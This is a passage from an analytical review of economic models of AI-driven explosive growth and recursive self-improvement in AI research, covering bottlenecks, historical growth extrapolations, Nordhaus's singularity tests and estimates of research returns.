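Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges in the published evidence. An explosion occurred in 49% of them, but Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are themselves rough choices. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is more robust, holding in 80% of the draws. However, the efficiency figure is an average of four sources that hardly agree. One implies improvement of only about 9% a year, which would cut the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 0.1. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments and excludes the possibility that AI takes over research completely. AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as a gain in efficiency.

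In some models, A stands for efficiency and AI does research as well as a person. Ord argues that these models describe an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, which need not become more intelligent. Ord regards this as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But unlimited AI labour of today's kind might do poorly at tasks with no clear way to score the answer, because much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers.

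### How quickly the loop can turn

In the equations so far, every improvement speeds up research immediately. But a laboratory has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help develop the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite improvement, so the total stays finite however large the improvements are. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord cites an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of improving computers and each doubling of their speed halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next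 takes one year, then six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

If no doubling can take less than a month, speed would increase 32-fold in just under four years, then double every month, or about 4,000-fold a year. This growth is exponential, so it never reaches a singularity, though the difference would matter little to most people living through it.

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time. AI can revise the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but these account for only a small part of the model's ability. Improving how a model learns from its initial data takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making equipment can take decades. On this view, progress will probably accelerate as machines replace slow human steps, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off near some limit. Neither type of explosion described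 by Aghion and colleagues would then continue for ever.

Accelerating growth need not lead to a singularity, even without a minimum time. For example, dA/dt = A log A produces a Type I explosion instead. Ord adds that monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would fit such a path, so they would not be evidence of an approaching singularity.

### Do past returns apply to machine researchers?

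All the thresholds depend on values of β that economists inferred from research by people. This is the weakest step in the argument, because those values could be too high or too low for research by machines.

Aghion and colleagues give two reasons why ideas have become harder to find. One is the burden of knowledge, meaning that people must learn more and more before they can contribute anything new. AI that could absorb far more of what is known might largely avoid this burden, so its β would be lower. The other is that researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first. Aghion and colleagues say that AI might overcome the limits of human researchers but would not change which ideas are left to find. Tadepalli gives examples of easy gains AI laboratories have already made, such as removing duplicated text from training data. A historical β combines the two effects, and it is hard to tell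 how much of it would remain if machines did the research.

Estimates of r for software may also be too high. Laboratories improved their programs while their computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments. In a software-only explosion, computing power would stay fixed. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite a range for r of 0.5 to 2 that allows for this, and the threshold is still well inside that range.

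The hardware figure matters more because it accounts for most of the total in the four-part condition. A β_H of 0.2 corresponds to r = 5, which is also Forethought's starting point. Its researchers reduce this to 3 because thinking accounts for perhaps 60% of the inputs to hardware research, double it to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models, and then lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. They also mention experts who believe current chip technology is close to fundamental limits. If β_H rose to 1, machines would have to take over all of hardware research, instead of 20%, for hardware alone to reach the threshold. The share needed across all four sectors would rise from 13% to 28%.

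Past estimates also come from workforces that grew over years, whereas automation could quickly add the equivalent of millions of researchers, many of them copies of the same model. These copies might take similar approaches and so duplicate each other's work more than people do, which would lower λ. If λ were 0.5, software research would explode only if β_S were below 0.5, half the current threshold.

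## Why growth might stay slow: bottlenecks in the economy

Faster research raises output only if it improves the tasks that are holding output back. The space shuttle Challenger exploded after launch in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened its rubber seals, or O-rings, and better computers would not have prevented this. The disaster partly inspired a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, and economists now call tasks that limit a whole process "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of recent work by Jones, uses this idea to explain why rapid progress in AI might do little for growth for a decade or two.

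### What a weak link does to output

Take an economy with two equally important tasks, whose outputs are x and y, and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Total output is then the harmonic mean of the two:

Y = 2 / (1/x + 1/y).

If x and y are both 1, total output is 1. Raising x to 10 increases total output to 1.82, and raising it to 100 increases it to 1.98. Even an infinite x gives only 2, because the economy still needs the other task. If machines became infinitely productive at a tenth of all tasks instead of half, output would rise by about 11%.

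Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a general rule. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Share of the economy automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (all software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.37 |
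| 33% (all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, at which unlimited free software would make the US less than 1% richer and unlimited free thinking would make it 19% richer. Jones is even more pessimistic in a later essay, summarised by Conversable Economist. He puts the gain from automating half of all inputs at 19%, which fits an elasticity of 0.2.

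The choice of elasticity affects these calculations more than almost anything else, as the bottom row of the table shows. Jones and Tonetti base theirs on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these estimates, because part of the measured substitution comes from machines taking over new tasks. They also note that the share of US business income that pays for computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. With an elasticity above 1, the share should have risen.

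Their calculation for cognitive work, however, assumes that displaced workers add nothing to the remaining tasks. Cognitive workers earn half of all wages in the example. If they were also half the workforce and could do the remaining jobs as well as the people already in them, output would rise by 48% instead of 19%, even before anyone built more machines. A lawyer would need time to retrain as an electrician, so 19% may be closer for the first few years.

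### Baumol's cost disease

Weak links also change how people spend money. In the two-task economy, each task starts with half of all spending. When machines make the first task ten times more productive, its price falls and its share of spending drops to 9%. After a hundredfold improvement, its share is 1%, and a further 1% improvement in that task raises total output by only 0.01%. The tasks that machines do well become cheaper and shrink as a share of the economy, so growth depends increasingly on the tasks that improve slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

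*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) notes that televisions have become cheap while health care and child care have become expensive. Demand can similarly limit the gains from efficiency within a single industry. If a pizzeria keeps getting more efficient, its customers will eventually want hamburgers instead, and better pizza ovens don't help make hamburgers.

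Cost disease also helps explain why a century of automation has not pushed the labour share towards zero. Automating a task shifts income from workers to the owners of machines, but some of it shifts back as machines get cheaper. Aghion and colleagues show that the two effects can balance, so that growth stays steady and workers keep a large share of income even when machines do nearly every task.

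### How automation produced growth in the past

Jones and Tonetti use this framework to trace the sources of American growth. They estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But if firms had used machines only for the tasks already automated in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Most growth came from automating more tasks, which removed weak links one after another.

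Suppose machines are so plentiful that only the tasks people still do limit output. As in research, automation lets people concentrate on fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, automating 1% of the remaining tasks raises the limit on output by about 1.4%. Jones and Tonetti find that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, which would raise the limit by 2.4% a year. This is close to the actual growth in the effective productivity of labour, 2.3% a year.

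A weak link therefore slows growth only as long as it stays in place. The low elasticity makes rapid growth harder, but whether it happens depends on the speed of automation. By the same rule, growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks each year, ten times the historical pace. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also answer the bottleneck argument this way. In their simulation, the explosion still happens despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough.

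Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates rely on an unusual source, ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which they asked to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over in different years. According to its answers, the automated share of tasks in US business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If the true pace of automation were half as fast, the estimated advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and other sources could explain almost all productivity growth. They report this check themselves and plan to repeat the measurement many times.

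### Simulating the next few decades

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which speeds up automation. In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the work. In a talk in May 2026, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones gave a newer figure of 13% for 2040.

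The fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are probably too early even if its assumptions about machines are right. Even in the slow simulation, growth eventually reaches 19% a year if human work dwindles but never quite disappears. That result depends heavily on the strength of the feedback between automation and research. Weakening the feedback by about 5% would cut the eventual growth rate to 9%, while strengthening it by slightly more than 5% would remove the limit on growth and produce an explosion. Either way, the transition would take generations.

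Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something between them. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply on a personal blog, accepts much of the model but forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. It traces nearly all of the difference to when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. It expects this around 2030, whereas the slower simulation implies the 2040s or later. After that, the remaining weak links would be things like energy, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks would no longer matter much.

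This seems a fair account of the disagreement, but the evidence for 2030 is thin. Bayesian Investor relies on METR's trend in the length of computer tasks AI can complete, and assumes physical work will follow the same trend. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks people may keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

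### Low estimates for the next ten years

A forecast of slow growth need not assume that the economy has weak links. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) estimates the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of economic activity that AI will affect by the average cost saving there. If AI affected 5% of the economy and cut costs there by 15%, for example, productivity would rise by 0.75%. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* gives Acemoglu's own result as 0.71% over ten years, or less than 0.1% a year, and contrasts it with scenarios by Anton Korinek in which growth reaches 18% a year.

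The multiplication is sound for small changes, but the accuracy of its result depends on the two inputs. Jones and Tonetti cite a reply by Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps the method but widens the range of affected occupations and adds an adoption schedule based on how quickly firms took up the commercial web and cloud computing. None of these calculations is much use for studying AI that does most jobs or automates research, because the method takes the affected share of the economy as given.

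How quickly that share grows depends on organisations as well as on AI. Conversable Economist notes that organisational and political change can be a weak link. Growth may therefore stay slow even if AI improves quickly.

History gives this view some support. Jones points out that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race for them. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and automating one part can make the rest more valuable.

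These precedents involve tools that people had to learn to use and fit into existing workplaces. AI that could do a whole job might need less reorganisation, and new firms could build themselves around it from the start. Governments might still forbid such AI. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, and conclude that none decisively rules it out. But they are not confident that such growth will come, partly because it is uncertain how strictly governments will regulate AI.

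### Five assumptions and a bet

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, combine many of these arguments. They are optimistic about the technology and believe an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. They also accept that a standard growth model with "seemingly innocuous" numbers can produce an economic explosion. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast. In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

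- Automation happens quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of shifting to things that still need human work or scarce materials.
- Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

Even 4–5% annual growth would double the economy in about 15 years. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1% over the next ten to double the economy in the same time.

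The condition about spending is Baumol's cost disease again, and looks the strongest of the five. The one about buyers is weaker. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that a mass-production economy must decline once automation is widespread, because the people who lose their wages are also the customers. But the income from machines goes to someone, who can spend it, invest it or pay tax on it. The Foundation for American Innovation agrees that profits would collapse if owners used all their income to build more machines, but it sees shortages of demand as temporary and expects governments and central banks to correct them. A slump could delay rapid growth for years, but seems unlikely to last for decades.

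Cyberattacks matter more in an economy with weak links. In the two-task example, making one task ten times more productive raises output by 82%, while losing nine tenths of that task cuts output by 82%. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) similarly argues that the benefits of AI have to wait until machines can do the vast majority of tasks, but someone who used it to hack the financial system could do great damage by breaking a single link. But attacks would have to keep getting worse to hold growth below 10%, because a single disaster lowers output once and leaves room for a rebound.

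Moll and Imas are probably too strict in requiring all five conditions. In the AK model with a = 1, full automation gives growth of 20% a year with no new technology, so explosive progress in research is not necessary. The conditions are also not independent, because AI good enough to automate the whole economy quickly could probably automate research too. If each condition has a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five could therefore be considerably higher than the 17% that independence would imply.

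Moll has also bet money on slow growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, which the parties agreed on the social network X in August 2026. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached at least a year earlier. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, recoveries from recessions do not count, and the population includes only human beings. MacAskill's side has staked $60,000 against Moll and Ho's $240,000, both adjusted for inflation.

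At these odds the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%, but the two sides haven't agreed on 20% as a forecast. The fast-growth side would be paid in a booming economy, when most people would need the money less, so someone betting on that side for personal gain should accept only if they think the probability is well above 20%. For the same reason, a sceptic could reasonably accept even if they think it is slightly above 20%. The bet is also narrower than the article's claim, since steady growth of 12% from 2030 would prove Moll and Imas wrong but Moll would still win the bet.

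### Bottlenecks that might never go away

Most of this dispute is about timing. Moll and Imas say they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100, and Jones thinks growth could well explode eventually, but slowly. Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years. The forecasters who expect 30% growth by 2040 mainly disagree with these economists about how soon machines will take over the remaining human tasks.

Whether fast growth could last depends on whether people will always have to do some essential work. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which machines never take over the last 3% of tasks. Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. In their slower simulation, this economy looks the same as a fully automated one for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from GDP figures during that time which of the two was coming.

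A permanent bottleneck could still allow a few decades of very fast growth before it took hold. People now do about 19% of tasks by Jones and Tonetti's measure. If that fell to 3% and workers moved freely to the tasks people still did, the limit on output would rise about 14-fold. If machines took over 17% of the tasks people still did each year, the economy could grow by 30% a year for ten years before it stalled. An essential human task therefore rules out endless acceleration, but not explosive growth, defined as growth of at least 30% a year.

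Some work may stay human because customers want a person to do it, however capable machines become. Machines can already pour coffee, but cafés in Washington still paid baristas more than $17 an hour in 2023. The Foundation for American Innovation attributes this to richer customers who like being served by people. Erdil and Besiroglu also discuss the taste for human-made goods but do not find it decisive. The effect on growth depends on how much people would spend on such goods and services. If they took 10% of spending and did not grow, the rest of the economy would have to grow by about 17% a year for total growth to reach 15%. If they took 60%, the rest would have to grow by about 38%.

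## What the historical record of growth shows

The forecasts discussed so far depend on what machines will be able to do and how soon. Another approach is to extrapolate from thousands of years of economic growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) finds two trends that lead to very different forecasts. Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within decades. But income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and if that trend continued, growth would stay at about 2%.

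### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the long acceleration by the growing number of people. An invention costs the same however many people go on to use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and all of them can use every one. Technology A then improves at a rate proportional to the population P:

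growth rate of A = gP,

where g is research productivity per person.

For most of history, better technology led to more people, not richer ones. When harvests improved, the population grew until income per person was back near its old level. If landowners receive a third of all income, technology that is 1% better can support about 3% more people, so

growth rate of P = 3gP.

When a population doubles, its growth rate therefore doubles too. Mathematically, the population becomes infinite at a finite date, as output does in a Type II explosion.

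Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population from one million BC, when there were perhaps 125,000 early humans, to 1990, when there were 5.3 billion people. Annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. This relationship accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% if longer periods are given more weight. Kremer gives no date for a singularity, but extending the relationship from the 1990 population gives a date around 2026. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to 2,000 years of population data and arrived at Friday, 13 November 2026, though the exact day was presumably a joke.

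Technology might have improved for some other reason and caused population to grow, so Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with each other. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their order in technology matched their order in land area, and so probably in starting population. The Old World came first, then the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, and last Flinders Island, where everyone had died out. The chance of five regions falling in this order at random is 1 in 120.

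Five regions are a very small sample, and they differed in more than size. The model also fits the regions' ranking better than their population densities. To match the Old World's density in 1500, the effect of population on growth has to be more than six times as strong as Kremer's estimate from world data. Even then, the model predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual density.

### One curve or several stages

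Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applies a similar idea to world output, Y. Apart from random shocks,

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ,

where s and B describe how output feeds back into growth, and δ allows for decay. In Roodman's preferred version, which uses data from 10,000 BC to 2019, B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Because of the shocks, the model produces a range of possible histories, and actual output mostly stays near the middle of it. Half of the simulated futures reach infinite output by 2047. Other choices of data move that date to 2041 or 2060. Davidson reports that the model's median date for the first year of growth above 30% is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

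When one of Roodman's simulations included a natural resource that production used up, the growth explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable, in both directions, than the last two centuries suggest.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) instead divides the past two million years into stages, each with its own constant growth rate. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and the industrial stage is heading for a doubling every 6.3 years. Growth was about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. Another jump of that size would make output double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson's method gives several possible dates for the jump, including 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, and 2067,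 2072, 2075 and 2120. A singularity would require such stages to keep following one another ever more quickly.

This is a lot to conclude from two jumps, or three if the growth of animal brains counts as an earlier stage. A slightly different formula, which adds the stages together, gives a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Hanson's preferred formula also implies that the world economy should have been growing by more than 5% a year by 2020. But Roodman notes that output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year.

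### Why the acceleration stopped

Kremer's feedback loop depends on extra output producing extra people. But a population can only grow so fast, and once technology improved faster than that, incomes began to rise. Richer parents then had fewer children, partly because their time was worth more and they spent more on each child's education. Davidson dates the break in this loop to about 1880. Worldwide, births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s.

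Machines could restore the loop, because firms can use output to build more of them no matter how rich people become. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would accelerate if AI could do all the work, including research. By their calculation, this would happen even though ideas are getting harder to find, and even if doubling the number of machines raised output by only about 60%.

The long-run record therefore supports only a forecast that depends on whether AI can replace human workers. If people keep doing most of the work, the record gives little reason to expect a growth explosion in 2047 or at any other date. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that recent steady growth came from a rising number of researchers, in which case growth should slow this century as population growth does. Davidson puts the chance of 30% growth at more than one in three if AI workers could replace people.

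### Problems with the record

Roodman's series for world output relies on assumptions for early periods. He assumes that people in 10,000 BC lived on $400 a year, and fills gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. Average income in the series falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer. Population estimates are also less independent than they look, because authors have often copied or adjusted each other's figures.

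Roodman tested how much this matters by raising or lowering all the figures, with the largest changes to the oldest ones. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. Errors that all run in one direction therefore seem to matter little, but this doesn't test the assumption linking income to population. When Roodman fitted the model to income per person alone, the typical simulated history exploded by 6600 BC. The model seems to work for total output mainly because, for most of history, growth in output was growth in population.

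A smooth curve may also hide separate periods with different causes. Hanson's best single accelerating curve misses the data by 10% on average and reaches infinity in 2004, while his three-stage version misses by 1.7%, though some of that improvement comes from having more parameters to adjust. But Roodman's model also underestimates growth in the nineteenth century, and Davidson notes that most research on very long-run growth describes one big change around the Industrial Revolution instead of a steady acceleration. If there was only one such change, the past gives little basis for predicting when another will come, though it doesn't rule one out.

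Recent growth is the most serious problem for the curve. US income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, while US population growth has dropped from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. World growth has been falling further behind Roodman's model since 1960. With data up to 2000, the model's median date for infinite output was 2031. Adding data up to 2019 pushed that date back to 2047, so over those 19 years the predicted singularity came only about three years closer.

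### Nordhaus's tests

An approaching singularity might show early signs in ordinary economic statistics. Nordhaus looked for them in US data. His model assumes that computers and software, or "information capital", improve by 10% a year and can substitute for labour with an elasticity of 1.25. Information capital gradually takes over production, and after about 70 years growth is too fast to fit on the paper's chart. Nordhaus counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity.

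| Expected sign of a singularity | What US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | From 1929 to 2012, the share tended to fall | Fail |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, and slightly less after 1990 | Fail |
| Capital takes a growing share of income | The share rose by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Pass: singularity around 2100 |
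| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, at a growing pace | The annual fall was 1.4% in 1960–90, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–12 | Fail |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output in all three periods | Fail |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Pass: singularity more than 100 years away |
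| Wages grow faster | Annual growth was 1.8% in 1960–90, 2.0% in 1990–2000 and 1.1% in 2000–13 | Fail |

Both passed tests are weak evidence. The date of 2100, give or take 20 years, depends on capital's share of income rising in a straight line until it reaches 80%, the level at which growth passes 20% in the model. Nordhaus warns that much of the rise may come from housing or measurement errors, which are unrelated to computers. In the test of information capital, the share made up of computers themselves fell from 0.7% in 1990 to 0.5% in 2012.

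Official statistics might miss some of the benefits of digital technology. If an airline uses better software to fill its planes, the gain shows up in the airline's output, so any missed benefits are mainly in what consumers buy. Consumers spent about 2.5% of GDP on information technology. If the statistics missed improvements in these products worth 10% a year, they would understate productivity growth by 0.25 percentage points. Nordhaus's paper gives 0.025, apparently an arithmetic error. An understatement of 0.25 points would help explain a productivity slowdown, but it is far too small to hide an approaching singularity.

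Nordhaus hoped the tests would serve as a running scoreboard, and he published a journal version of his paper in 2021. Jones and Tonetti later found that computers' share of US business income has fallen since 2000, which counts against an approaching singularity. Their finding is relevant to the test of information capital, though it measures income instead of the capital stock.

Davidson accepts the results as a reason to doubt that growth will explode within about 20 years, but not as a guide to what happens later. This seems right, because the tests are designed to detect a gradual takeover by information capital. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. If AI suddenly made research much faster, or became able to replace workers it could only assist before, the economy could fail most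 of the tests until shortly before growth took off. A straight-line projection of an accelerating process is also likely to give too late a date.

### Slow diffusion or small effects

AI could have little effect on national productivity because few firms use it well, or because it doesn't help much even when they do. Total productivity would rise by 1% if AI raised it by 10% in a tenth of the economy, or by 1% everywhere. Further gains would follow only in the first case, where most of the benefit would come as other firms caught up.

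Surveys of AI adoption are of limited help because they usually count the firms or workers that use AI, so a firm that drafts a few emails with it counts the same as one that has rebuilt its whole business around it. Output figures can also mislead, because building a data centre adds to GDP straight away, even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for it. The time that staff spend learning and reorganising takes them away from other work now, while any benefit comes later.

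Small changes in productivity growth are also hard to detect. Suppose growth varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. A lasting rise of 3 points would then stand out within a year or two. A rise of half a point, about what Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation produces by 2075, would take around 36 years to distinguish from chance by the usual statistical standard. Economists could therefore detect an explosion quickly from national figures, but they can't yet use those figures to distinguish the slow start of an explosion from a small effect.

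A few years of fast growth would not settle whether AI is speeding up growth. In Nordhaus's data, US productivity growth rose after 1990 as computers spread, then fell back after the mid-2000s. It would be more informative to compare firms that have reorganised around AI with similar firms that have not. Even that comparison could mislead, because well-run firms may adopt AI first, and they would probably have grown faster than the others even without it.

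## Measuring whether AI research is speeding itself up

If AI is speeding up its own development, the effect should appear inside AI laboratories long before it appears in GDP. Economists look for it by comparing how much research goes into a technology with how fast the technology improves.

### Chips and the whole economy

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by the earnings of a highly educated worker, so a researcher who earns twice as much counts double.

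The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, but keeping up that pace now takes 18 times as many researchers, so research productivity has fallen 18-fold. Across the whole US economy, research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, because research effort rose 23-fold while productivity growth slowed.

Both declines are steep, but β, the measure of diminishing returns, is only 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. The economy figure comes from the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), and is close to the 3.1 in the earlier examples. They calculate β by dividing the annual fall in research productivity by the annual growth of the technology itself, which is 7% divided by 35% for chips and about 5% divided by 1.5% for the economy. Transistors per chip increased roughly three-million-fold while the chip industry's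 research increased 18-fold, whereas the economy's productivity only about tripled with a 23-fold increase in research.

The figure for chips depends on whose research is counted and how progress is measured. If only Intel's research is counted, research productivity fell 347-fold and β is about 0.4. If the useful work a chip can do had grown half as fast as its transistor count, β would also be 0.4, and fully automated hardware research would contribute 2.5 instead of 5 to the four-part condition for explosive growth.

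### Estimates for AI software

Researchers have made similar estimates for software, usually of a parameter called r, which has to exceed 1 for fully automated research to accelerate. Tadepalli lists central estimates of 0.83 for chess programs, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The language model estimate comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who give a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

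Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that once AI does all AI research, values between 1.2 and 1.9 would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, if nothing else got in the way.

Progress speeds up much faster at the top of that range than at the bottom. In the earlier equation for AI that does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, suppose λ = 1 and software efficiency starts improving at a pace that would triple it in a year. With r = 1.9, progress becomes ten times faster after 1.7 years, when software is about 130 times more efficient. With r = 1.2, the same speedup takes nearly five years and a millionfold improvement in efficiency, and software may reach its limits well before then.

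### Is the loop already strong enough?

People still do much of the research, so a value of r above 1 doesn't show that progress is feeding on itself today. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, test for that directly. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Their condition is

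(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

Algorithmic efficiency, A, rises as the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls. When A improves by 1%, the last factor gives the resulting percentage rise in capability, the middle factor converts that rise into extra research effort, and the return to research gives the further improvement in A that this effort eventually produces. If the further improvement is more than 1%, each round of improvement is larger than the one before.

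The condition follows from Jones's equation, with research effort R in place of the number of researchers. If a 1% rise in A raises R by e%, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λe−β). This rate rises with A only if λe > β, which is the same as (λ/β) × e > 1. The term λ/β is the return to research, and e combines the other two factors.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. In Epoch's data, a model trained with 2.7 times as much computing power scores about 6.5 points higher. Each additional point therefore takes roughly 15% more computing power or, if the two are interchangeable, algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, so making algorithms 15% more efficient takes 15% more research effort. The loop can therefore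 sustain itself only if each one-point gain in capability makes AI research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller than 15% a point. When Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, while 15% a point would have produced a more than ninefold gain.

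### How fragile the comparison is

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year. For efficiency, they rely on a 2024 estimate, but other estimates range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole development process. For effort, they have figures for the growth of staff at leading laboratories (two- to threefold a year) and of the world's stock of AI chips (3.3-fold a year), but not for how laboratories divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

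The table recalculates both sides of the comparison under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Gain per point needed | Gain per point estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Staff contribute a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |

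If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the loop may already be above the threshold. Tadepalli's separate model is most sensitive to the same rate. Knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

The fourfold gain is weak evidence. According to gentic.news, it is the median answer from a March 2026 poll that asked 130 research staff to estimate how much Claude Mythos Preview raised their own output. The 16 points, however, are for a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Staff are also only one input to research. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff contribute a third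 of research effort, quadrupling their output raises total effort by about 60%, or 3% a point.

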